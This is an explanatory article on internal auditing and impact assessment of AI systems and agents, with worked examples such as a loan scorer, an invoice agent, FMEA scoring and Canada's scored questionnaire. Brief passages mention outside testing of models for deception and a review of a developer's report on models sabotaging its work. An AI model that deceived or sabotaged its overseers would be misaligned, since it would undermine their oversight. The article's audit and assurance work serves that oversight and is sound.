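# Auditing and assessing AI systems inside organisations, and the difficulty of doing so for AI agents

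## What audits, impact assessments and AI agents are

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) check their own systems in two main ways. Before a system goes into use, staff may write an impact assessment, a structured description of whom the system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation's own auditors may also carry out an internal audit to check whether the system and the measures around it work as claimed. Both practices began outside computing. Lenders, employers and public agencies first applied them to software that scores and sorts people. They now face the harder case of AI agents, which take actions of their own, such as paying a bill or changing a customer's record. The organisation that develops a system is its provider, and the one that uses it in its own work is its deployer, though one company can be both.

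### Internal audit and impact assessment

ISO, the international federation of standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. Evidence means records, statements of fact or other verifiable information. Suppose a bank's policy requires two people to sign off every change to its credit model. An auditor would use the policy as the criterion and the change records as evidence, and would report a finding if three of forty changes carried only one signature.

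The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, describes internal auditing as an independent and objective service that provides assurance and advice. It covers governance, risk management and controls, so its scope is wider than any piece of software. Assurance here means a statement, backed by evidence, that these things work. A control is any measure that prevents, limits or detects a failure, such as an approval step, an access limit or an alert.

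In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort what an AI audit can examine into levels. A model-level audit covers the model's own behaviour and abilities. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access limits, logging and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who may approve or stop a release. They write about developers of the most capable models, but the levels fit a bank or a ministry just as well. They judge, from reasoning rather than measurement, that model-level findings go out of date fastest, because models and the methods for misusing them keep changing, while governance changes slowly.

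An impact assessment describes a system's purpose, the people it might affect and the harms it could do them, then sets out remedies. ISO/IEC 42005 is the international standard for these assessments. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from impact assessments by their outcomes. An effective external audit has to reach a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on, whereas most proposals for impact assessments have an organisation assess itself. This distinction is less clear for internal audits, which may give only limited assurance or advice. Timing and task distinguish the two better, because the assessor forecasts effects and proposes measures, and the auditor later checks whether those measures exist and work. For example, if a bank promises in its assessment to review refused loans every quarter, its auditors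 can use that promise as a criterion.

### Model evaluation and monitoring

Two other activities are often called auditing. Model evaluation is the testing of a model's abilities or behaviour, typically before release and on a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark. Monitoring is the continuous observation of a system in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, defines evaluation as anything that measures properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit can include both. It is an audit because a qualified party works through the evidence systematically to give assurance.

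AI developers already commission outside groups such as METR to test models for dangerous capabilities, but Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone provides assurance over these companies' governance and organisational controls.

Good benchmark results also don't establish how a system will behave once people depend on it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that data changes over time, users change their behaviour in response to outputs, and a failure may lie in the data pipeline rather than the model. Companies can also tune a product to the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. The paper proposes treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor specifies a constraint, such as a limit on unfairness between groups, and keeps estimating the risk that the running system violates it.

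A 2026 report by NIST, the US standards institute, sorts the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories. One of them, functionality, covers whether a system continues to work as intended. Vadlamani and colleagues adopt the six categories but call them audits, though most people would call them monitoring. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for tests of the technology and uses "assurance" for those tests combined with checks on process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. So a company that reports having audited its system may have run a benchmark, watched a dashboard or spent months examining its controls. The roles are easier to distinguish than the terms. A team that monitors a system is operating a control, and an auditor tests whether that control works, including whether anyone responds to the alerts.

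### First, second and third parties

Writers also classify audits by who does them, and here too ISO and AI researchers use different terms. ISO's terms come from supplier audits and company certification. AI research follows the usage in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people and organisations that audit algorithms.

| | ISO's usage | Usual meaning in writing on AI |
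|---|---|---|
| First party | The organisation itself, or someone acting on its behalf | An in-house team |
| Second party | Someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer checking a supplier | A contractor working for the organisation |
| Third party | An independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a regulator | Someone with no contract with the organisation, such as a journalist |

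If an employer hires a consultancy to check the employer's own recruitment software, the consultancy is a first-party auditor under ISO's definition but a second-party auditor in the AI literature. A certification body working under contract is also a second party in the AI literature, because of its contract, but ISO counts it as a third party.

The researchers Wilson and Mislove, working as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The study was published at a conference, and pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit". Many members of the conference's research community objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and employed several of its co-authors.

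Vadlamani and colleagues describe internal teams as having "white-box" access, meaning that they can examine the model, its code and its training data. Outside researchers mostly have "black-box" access, which lets them only send inputs and read outputs. However, Costanza-Chock and colleagues observe that companies seldom publish the results of first-party audits, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone acted on the recommendations. An exception came in 2018, when news broke that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

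### The three lines

An auditor can work inside an organisation without answering to the people who run the system being audited. The IIA's three lines model divides the work into three roles. First-line staff deliver the product or service and manage its risks from day to day. For a credit model, these are the lending department and the engineers who operate the model. Second-line staff, in areas such as compliance, security or risk management, advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance about how well the organisation manages its risks, and is accountable primarily to the governing body, usually a board. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan, and can meet the chief audit executive without management present.

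Second-line work can closely resemble auditing, but the IIA considers it part of management and therefore never fully independent, whatever the reporting lines. Internal auditors keep their independence by taking no management decisions and by declining to give assurance on activities they recently ran. Small organisations struggle with this, and ISO accepted in the 2018 edition of its guidelines that their internal auditors may not be fully independent of what they audit. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a new version of the Three Lines Model, issued on 8 July 2026 and written mainly for boards. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

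By this standard, much first-party AI auditing is not internal audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues give teams at Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google as examples of first-party auditors, and say that many large technology companies put such teams inside their engineering departments. Management can close these teams. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, reports that Twitter's ethics and accountability team was gone soon after Elon Musk took over the company, and that Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

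### Where the practices came from

Impact assessment grew out of environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the results in an Environmental Impact Statement. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that these statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but credits them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science.

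Internal audit began in companies. Gomez and colleagues trace it to the 1930s, and The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) gives 1941 as the institute's founding year. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies now normally have internal auditors, though not every organisation must have them.

Audits of algorithms drew public attention in the 2010s largely through the work of outsiders. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that scored criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. It found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score matched the same likelihood of reoffending in either group. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool supports both claims, each under its own definition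 of fairness. The two sides disagreed about which definition to apply, so more evidence of the same kind could not have settled the dispute. Gender Shades, another influential outside audit, examined commercial facial analysis software in 2018. In 2020 Raji and colleagues published a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems.

In April 2018, the AI Now Institute extended impact assessment to algorithms in a proposal by Reisman and colleagues for US public agencies. An agency would first publish its definition of an "automated decision system". It would then disclose each existing or planned system, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and draw up a plan to give outside researchers access. It would do all this before committing to use the system. The public could comment, and could challenge an inadequate assessment before an oversight body or in court.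 The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

The proposal covered systems regardless of how an agency acquired them, because the data company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues contrasted their scheme with the data protection impact assessments required by European law, which apply to companies as well as public bodies but need not be published and do not involve outside researchers. Of the scheme's five elements, only the self-assessment happens inside the agency. The other four are outside review, public notice, public comment and a right of challenge, so an organisation that adopts only the self-assessment drops every part that lets outsiders correct it. The AI Now Institute later grew wary of the approach, warning that audits put the main burden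 of accountability on those with the fewest resources and draw attention away from structural reform.

### AI agents

Most of these ideas took shape around systems that produce a score or a recommendation. An AI agent plans and takes actions over several steps through software tools, with limited human involvement. There is no agreed definition, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, acknowledges, but its list of parts is a good way in:

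- The **model**, usually a large language model, interprets inputs and produces the plan, a series of steps towards the goal.
- **Instructions** in ordinary language set the agent's role and its limits.
- **Memory** holds information from earlier interactions or from outside sources.
- **Tools** let the agent act on other systems, for example by writing to a database or making a payment. Standard protocols connect it to those tools and to other agents.
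- **Controls** include access limits, human approvals and guardrails, which are checks that constrain what the agent does before, during or after an action.
- **Logs** record actions and decisions. The stored record from which an auditor reconstructs what happened is the audit trail.

An organisation can change one part of an agent without changing the rest. If an administrator gives an agent permission to delete files as well as read them, the model and its benchmark results stay the same, but the agent can now do damage that it could not do before.

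IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. An agent confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off test area) has a small action space, while one that operates a whole computer and browser can do nearly anything a person at the keyboard could. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. At the lowest level, a person approves every action. At higher levels, the agent needs approval only for significant steps, then only for critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest level, a person only observes and may audit the actions afterwards.

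An agent's autonomy and the size of its action space can vary independently. A research agent with read-only access has a small action space, but it has high autonomy if it chooses its own sources and methods. An agent that follows a rigid script for closing customer accounts has little autonomy, but its few permitted actions can do real harm.

### Two invented systems

The first example is a loan scorer, software that reads each loan application to a bank and returns a score. A loan officer looks at the score and decides whether to lend. The scorer has no tools and cannot approve or refuse anybody. Its errors reach applicants through the officer's decisions, so an auditor has to examine how the officer uses the scores as well as the software, because an officer who follows every score does little to catch them.

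The second system is an invoice agent. It reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and pays the supplier, making 2,000 payments a month. Only payments of 5,000 euros or more need a person's approval first. On IMDA's scale of human involvement, the agent operates while a human approves the critical steps. Its action space is narrow but includes moving money out of the company. The limit applies to each payment and not to the total, so if all 2,000 payments were just under it, the agent would pay out almost 10 million euros in a month without human approval. A supplier could also avoid the approval step by splitting a bill for 9,000 euros into two invoices of 4,500.

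## How an internal audit is carried out

A bank building the loan scorer can have its auditors start work before the system scores any applicants. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for this: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors have long relied on written records of how a product was developed. Their audit criteria are the organisation's own AI principles, such as fairness or privacy, because the industry had no agreed standards. The researchers acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. The audit would also be less strict at a company whose principles demand little.

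An imaginary consultancy with two clients illustrates the procedure. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth. Because both cases are invented, they explain the method but are not evidence of how many problems it would catch.

### The five stages

During scoping, the auditors work mostly from documents rather than with the system itself. The product team gives them the product's requirements and a statement of the principles it should meet. The auditors look at comparable systems, inside the company or at competitors, for harms to investigate. They then write an ethical review of whom the system is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment that rates how severe the harms would be in the setting where people will use it. Both documents are part of the audit. Raji and colleagues want independent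 experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. The photo booth can do little harm beyond annoying or excluding some customers. An error by the child abuse tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family, so a company could reasonably turn that project down at this point.

Mapping covers how the team built the system and who made which choices. The auditors list the people involved, chart the development process, read the existing records and interview engineers and managers. Interviews matter partly because performance figures don't show the value judgements behind them. A lower threshold for flagging child abuse catches more real cases but also brings more innocent families under suspicion, and the auditors should find out who chose the threshold and why. They also start a failure analysis, which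 will determine what they test. Mapping does not lead to a decision on the launch, though for the child abuse tool even the first list of failures includes threats to the company's safety principle.

In artefact collection, the auditors use a checklist to confirm that every document the development process should have produced exists. These include model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it performs for different groups, and datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected and what it contains. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the people in its photographs are 45 or younger. The audit review cannot begin until the checklist is complete, so poor record-keeping alone can delay a launch. Auditors may order the product team to write missing documents, or write them themselves. Writing them themselves is hard to reconcile with the profession's rules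 on independence, because the auditors would then be judging their own records.

Auditors do most of the hands-on work in the testing stage. To provoke the failures they have listed, they feed the system inputs such as unusual smiles, or family profiles that vary in features linked to race or income. They then rate each risk as high, mid or low in a chart. The rating combines the failure's likelihood, estimated from how often it occurred in the tests, with its severity, based on the social impact assessment and the interviews.

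In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree a plan of remedies with the engineers. They also write a summary report, based on a file of all the records of the system's development. For the smile detector, the remedies might include retraining on more varied faces and leaving the feature off by default. The company could launch it once these were done. The child abuse tool might stall or never launch, depending partly on whether the team can carry out the remedies.

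The auditors can only advise the company's leadership, which makes the decision. Raji and colleagues do not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, though they suggest that companies could set thresholds as safety engineers do. Without a threshold fixed in advance, a product team can argue that almost any gap is small enough.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

The failure analysis that runs through these stages is a standard tool of safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways in which a design could fail, works out the effects of each failure, and ranks them so that it can deal with the worst first. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of AI products, and they do not prescribe a scoring scale. A common version in engineering gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

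- **Severity (S)** is how bad the effect would be.
- **Occurrence (O)** is how often the failure is likely to happen.
- **Detection (D)** is how likely the existing controls are to miss it, so 10 means that they almost certainly would.

The product of the three, S × O × D, is the risk priority number, which can range from 1 to 1,000. Here is how the bank's team might score three failures of the loan scorer, with invented numbers:

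| Failure | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are too low for people with short credit histories | The bank refuses people who would have repaid | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 |
| Loan officers follow the score without reading the application | The scorer's errors reach applicants unchecked | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |
| The software counts missing debt records as zero debt | The bank lends to people who cannot repay | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

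The ranking depends on which scores the team uses. The missing debt records rank first on severity alone. The failure involving the loan officers ranks first when severity is multiplied by occurrence, scoring 42 against 35 and 24 for the other two. The low scores for applicants with short credit histories rank first only when the team also includes how hard each failure is to detect, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The chart that Raji and colleagues use in the testing stage combines only likelihood and severity, so it could rank this failure too low.

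The team can also use the numbers to compare remedies. Suppose the bank has staff re-examine a sample of refused applications every quarter, so the team lowers the detection score from 9 to 4. The product falls to 7 × 5 × 4 = 140, and the loan officers become the top priority. The improvement is real only if the reviews take place and somebody acts on them, which an auditor can check.

The scores are judgements, and multiplying them gives a false impression of precision. A catastrophic failure that is very rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, while a minor nuisance with scores of 3, 4 and 5 scores 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. A team can avoid overlooking severe failures by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

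### Risk-based auditing

Raji and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen which system to audit. Professional internal auditors have to choose what to audit across a whole organisation, and they base the choice on risk. Under The IIA's 2025 guide *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, the chief audit executive first studies the organisation's strategy and controls, then ranks its risks, estimates the staff and money needed, and proposes a plan to the board and senior management.

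The ranking starts from a list of everything auditable, which auditors call the audit universe. For the bank, this would include the loan scorer and the invoice agent alongside payroll, branch security and hundreds of other units. Auditors usually rate each risk by likelihood and impact. They give priority to residual risk, which is the risk that remains with existing controls in place. To find the units that matter, Gomez and colleagues also suggest tracing the steps by which a risk could lead to harm and treating each control along the way as a candidate for audit. In their example, a criminal uses an AI model for a major cyberattack. The candidates include the developer's tests for hacking ability, the filter on the model's outputs, the monitoring of its users and the process for approving a release.

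The board, or one of its committees, then approves a plan that usually covers the next twelve months. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allots 100 days in the first quarter to the tests for hacking ability and 80 days in the third quarter to incident response, partly because nobody has tested it. The IIA's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the IIA advises more frequent ones where risks change quickly. A plan can become outdated within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

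In each audit on the plan, auditors test controls in two ways. In a test of design, they check whether a control would manage the risk if everyone followed it, and in a test of operation, they check whether it works in practice. The invoice agent's approval limit of 5,000 euros fails the test of design even if staff have never skipped an approval, because suppliers can get round it by splitting their bills.

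To test whether the approval control works in practice, an auditor could draw a random sample of the larger payments and check each one for an approval. If 2% of these payments went out without one, a sample of 40 would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of including at least one of them. The auditor would need a sample of about 149 to raise that chance to 95%. Since the approvals are digital records, the auditor could instead use a database query to check every payment, provided that the records are complete and unaltered.

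The audit report gives each finding a risk rating, a recommendation, a response from management and a named owner. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a developer deletes records of conversations before its investigators can use them, and the auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. The auditors ask for proof of the change before they close the finding. They also state in the report how much confidence it offers. "Reasonable assurance" requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, while "limited assurance" is weaker and applies when the auditors did less work or saw less evidence.

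### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the companies building the most capable models should adopt this system because outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report. In a 2024 revision, Schuett found no public evidence that any leading developer had an internal audit function.

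Internal auditors could examine a developer's model testing and safety measures. A developer may never test for some dangerous abilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Leading developers have also promised to pause development if their safety measures fall short, but a pause is so expensive that staff have strong reasons to conclude that the measures are adequate. Schuett would therefore have auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers, though this is not a typical part of their job.

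The supporting evidence comes from other industries, where studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The link may not be causal, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also discusses the 2023 dispute at OpenAI, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt that he had withheld information, but accepts that nobody can tell what an audit function would have changed. The clearest practical obstacle is a shortage of people who know both AI and auditing.

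Gomez and colleagues take up the question of how to build such a function. They compare audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance:

| Level | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast findings go stale | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | Fast | Whether the company can prevent theft of the model |
| System | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast | How often attacks on the model succeed |
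| Governance | Low | Low | Slowly | Whether the technical controls work |
| All three combined | High | Medium | Slowly | – |

Model-level audits are expensive because they need scarce specialists and secure access to the training process, and they can delay a release. Governance audits need little more than interviews and documents, but they can miss serious technical failures. Equifax, a credit reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. All the ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are still a good reason not to rely on governance audits alone just because they are cheap.

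**Staffing.** An in-house team knows the company and keeps sensitive material internal, but outsiders may not trust its conclusions. An outside firm can be brought in quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive data and may also be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in specialists for particular audits. Companies can change the arrangement as they grow. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

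**Frequency.** Across industries, auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year, moderate risks every one to two years and low risks every two to three. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI models are released roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between yearly audits. They suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent audits for the fastest-changing risks. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and can respond to an incident, but it usually gives only limited assurance. Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time, which spares staff repeated requests for evidence. However, the software is expensive to build, and someone has to audit it too.

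**Access to information.** The IIA's standards expect auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI developer, this could include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and a thief who copied them could run it without any safeguards. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information by what an auditor can do with them:

- **Structural** information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, sets out who is supposed to decide what. It carries little security risk, and they see no good reason to withhold it.
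- **Procedural** information, such as system documentation and test methods, allows an auditor to judge the design of a control.
- **Operational** information, such as interviews and incident records, reveals whether people follow the procedures. At Boeing, audits of the 737 MAX programme found written procedures that staff systematically failed to follow.
- **Technical** information, such as logs, test results and model weights, is essential for auditing the model or the systems around it, and is the most dangerous to share.

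Companies can give auditors partial access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, access to the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. A company can also have auditors work in a sealed computing environment from which they cannot copy anything. Gomez and colleagues think that if a company still withholds the technical evidence, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

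### What the IIA, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code ask for

The *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (The IIA, 2024) is guidance, unlike The IIA's global standards, which bind its profession. It advises auditors to start by asking many departments "How is AI being used?", because few organisations manage AI centrally. Auditors should then work with management on an inventory that records each system's purpose, users, manager, overseer, tools and risks. They should also ask executives who is responsible for AI risk, and find out which of the organisation's data the systems use. In this way, the bank's auditors might learn that a department had started using an invoice agent without telling anyone. The framework includes a quick-start checklist, which each organisation should adapt, and aims for reasonable assurance rather than certainty.

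ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. An organisation that adopts the standard must conduct internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether it works in practice. The organisation must define the criteria and scope of each audit, choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records as evidence.

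Such an audit assesses the management system rather than any particular model. An auditor might confirm that the bank assesses every new model for unfairness and acts on the results, without independently testing the loan scorer. Conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore weak evidence that a given system is fair or safe.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with boards. It is also voluntary, and it gives developers a way to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it face less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale, or "systemic risk". In Commitment 8, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise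 to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** of how the company manages systemic risk goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** go to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** to the board that the company's risk management is adequate goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, with the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent", and of outside assurance where appropriate.

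A company that follows this allocation, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to meet the measure. It can also choose another arrangement, and the Code mentions internal auditors only "if available", so signing the Code does not oblige a developer to create an internal audit department. In smaller companies, the board can periodically assess how the company manages risk. Boards must also monitor whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories also promise a healthy risk culture, and the Code suggests evidence that an auditor could readily check, such as anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

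### Can employees audit their employer?

Internal auditors depend on the organisation they audit for their salaries and careers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes internal audits as self-assessment and describes a growing consensus that conflicts of interest may undermine them as assurance for outsiders. The paper was written by people affiliated with BABL AI, a company that performs external audits, so they have a commercial interest too. But Raji and colleagues, most of whom were at Google, also accept that internal auditors share an interest with the teams they examine, and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management".

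Internal auditors protect their independence mainly by reporting to the board, which makes it harder for an executive to bury a finding or dismiss the person who made it. Even so, Schuett cites research on how senior managers informally influence auditors, and considers independence a constant struggle for every audit function. Reporting to the board also doesn't help when the board and management share an interest. If a profitable loan-scoring system treats some applicants unfairly, those applicants have no seat on the board, and the directors may be as reluctant as the executives to withdraw the system.

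Co-sourcing brings in people whose careers are outside the company, but the company still chooses them, pays them and decides what they see. Gomez and colleagues cite a review by the testing group METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive underlying evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets and still let METR identify where the evidence was weak, but METR had to trust much of what Anthropic told it.

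The best argument for using employees is that they have more access. Raji and colleagues observe that outsiders with black-box access usually test a finished product after it has already affected people. Employees can also examine earlier versions of the model and interview the engineers while there is still time to change the design. An outsider who tested the loan scorer might find that it gives low scores to people with short credit histories, but an internal auditor could also find out that the team knew about the problem when it launched the scorer.

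The objection is therefore much stronger against some uses of an internal audit than others. A board that wants to know whether its controls work has good reason to rely on its own auditors, if it protects them and wants to hear bad news, but a refused applicant or a regulator has much less reason to accept the same report on trust. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* offers a way to combine internal and external audits, in which the internal team runs the tests and an external auditor checks the quality of its evidence against public criteria and publishes some of the results. This costs less than repeating every test and separates the people who do the testing from those who vouch for it. The paper acknowledges that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. An external auditor who sees only the internal team's files may never learn about a test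 that the team chose not to run.

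## What an impact assessment asks and how it is scored

An impact assessment written before launch can give internal auditors many of the criteria they need. Organisations use very different forms for these assessments. An international standard leaves most choices to the organisation, while Canada's government turns the answers into a score that determines the safeguards. Microsoft has a template for its own product teams. The European Union already requires an assessment for risky uses of personal data, and from December 2027 it will require another for some uses of AI.

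### ISO/IEC 42005

The most general instrument is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which gives guidance to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the international law firm CMS, the standard does not require certification.

Under the standard, an organisation decides in advance when to carry out an assessment and which changes call for a new one. The final ISO/IEC draft of January 2025 lists possible triggers, including a new intended use, new users, different data, a change in the system's performance and a change in the law. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change, so a bank that wanted to extend its loan scorer from car loans to mortgages would update the assessment first.

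Organisations with many systems can use a short questionnaire to decide which ones need a full assessment. If they do, they should write down what counts as "high-risk", because a careless definition can leave out systems that need a full assessment. If the bank defined high-risk systems as those that make decisions without a person, the loan scorer would not get a full assessment, because a loan officer makes the decision.

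The organisation also sets the scope, which can be a whole system or one component, and considers whether several connected systems need a single assessment. It assigns people to find the staff and money, contact interested parties such as labour representatives, report the results and arrange approval.

Some uses need extra scrutiny. ISO/IEC calls a use "sensitive" if it can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies, and "restricted" if laws, company policies or contracts constrain it. The organisation sets its own thresholds for these categories. According to CMS, it should base them on the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and should record what happens when a system crosses one. It should also specify who signs off an assessment and when someone outside has to validate it. It should review the assessment periodically.

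The rest of the standard covers what to write down, starting with the system's functions, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses. The loan scorer's intended use might be to help loan officers judge applications for personal loans. An unintended use is any use the system wasn't designed for, such as setting credit limits for existing customers. The assessors then describe the data and its quality, the algorithms and models, and the deployment environment, including where and in which languages people will use the system. If the bank trained the scorer on applicants from one country and plans to use it in another, the assessors should notice the mismatch at this point.

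Next, the assessors identify the people the system directly affects, such as loan applicants, and other interested parties, such as guarantors and loan officers. They describe the benefits and harms to these people, including those related to fairness, privacy and reliability. CMS adds that they should estimate the size and likelihood of each impact, and document how different objectives interact. For example, the bank could collect more data about people with short credit histories, which might make their scores more accurate but would intrude further on their privacy.

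The assessors also consider failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC defines as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. An example is a loan officer following every score without reading the application. The definition excludes break-ins by criminals, who are not intended users, so the bank would need to cover such attacks elsewhere, for instance in a security assessment. The document ends with the measures the organisation will take to address the harms and benefits.

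An annex to the standard provides a template, but the standard has no common scale for scoring the result. Two banks could follow the standard carefully, set different thresholds and treat the same loan-scoring system differently.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a common scale. Its departments must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department could not exempt a loan scorer the way the bank's careless definition did.

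The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers match what the team built. The department publishes the second set of results in English and French on a government website. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

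Each answer about risk can add points to a raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169. Answers about consultation and safeguards add up to a separate mitigation score, with a maximum of 77. The tool then combines the two scores:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the final score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score.

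The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels. Level I covers 0 to 25% (little or no impact), Level II 26 to 50% (moderate), Level III 51 to 75% (high) and Level IV 76 to 100% (very high).

The tool applies to federal departments and not to private banks, so suppose that a department uses the loan scorer in a public lending programme. The points in the last column are invented, but the maximums are the real ones:

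| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Loan scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation and the clients' vulnerability | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System, including its capabilities and who developed it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision, meaning the type of decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on rights, health, economic interests and so on | 20 | 52 | 29 |
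| Data, including personal information and its quality | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **98** |

Suppose the department earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%. It gets no deduction, so the final score is 98, or 58% of 169, and the loan scorer is a Level III system. With one more mitigation point, the department would reach 80.5% and get the 15% deduction. The final score would then be 98 × 0.85 = 83.3, or 49% of 169, and the system would be Level II.

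This cliff affects any system with a raw score from 87 to 99, and a similar one moves systems with raw scores from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. The score gives departments near the 62-point threshold a strong incentive to find one more point, but no incentive to do more once they reach it. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that earned none of them could still get the deduction, because the other safeguards are worth up to 67.

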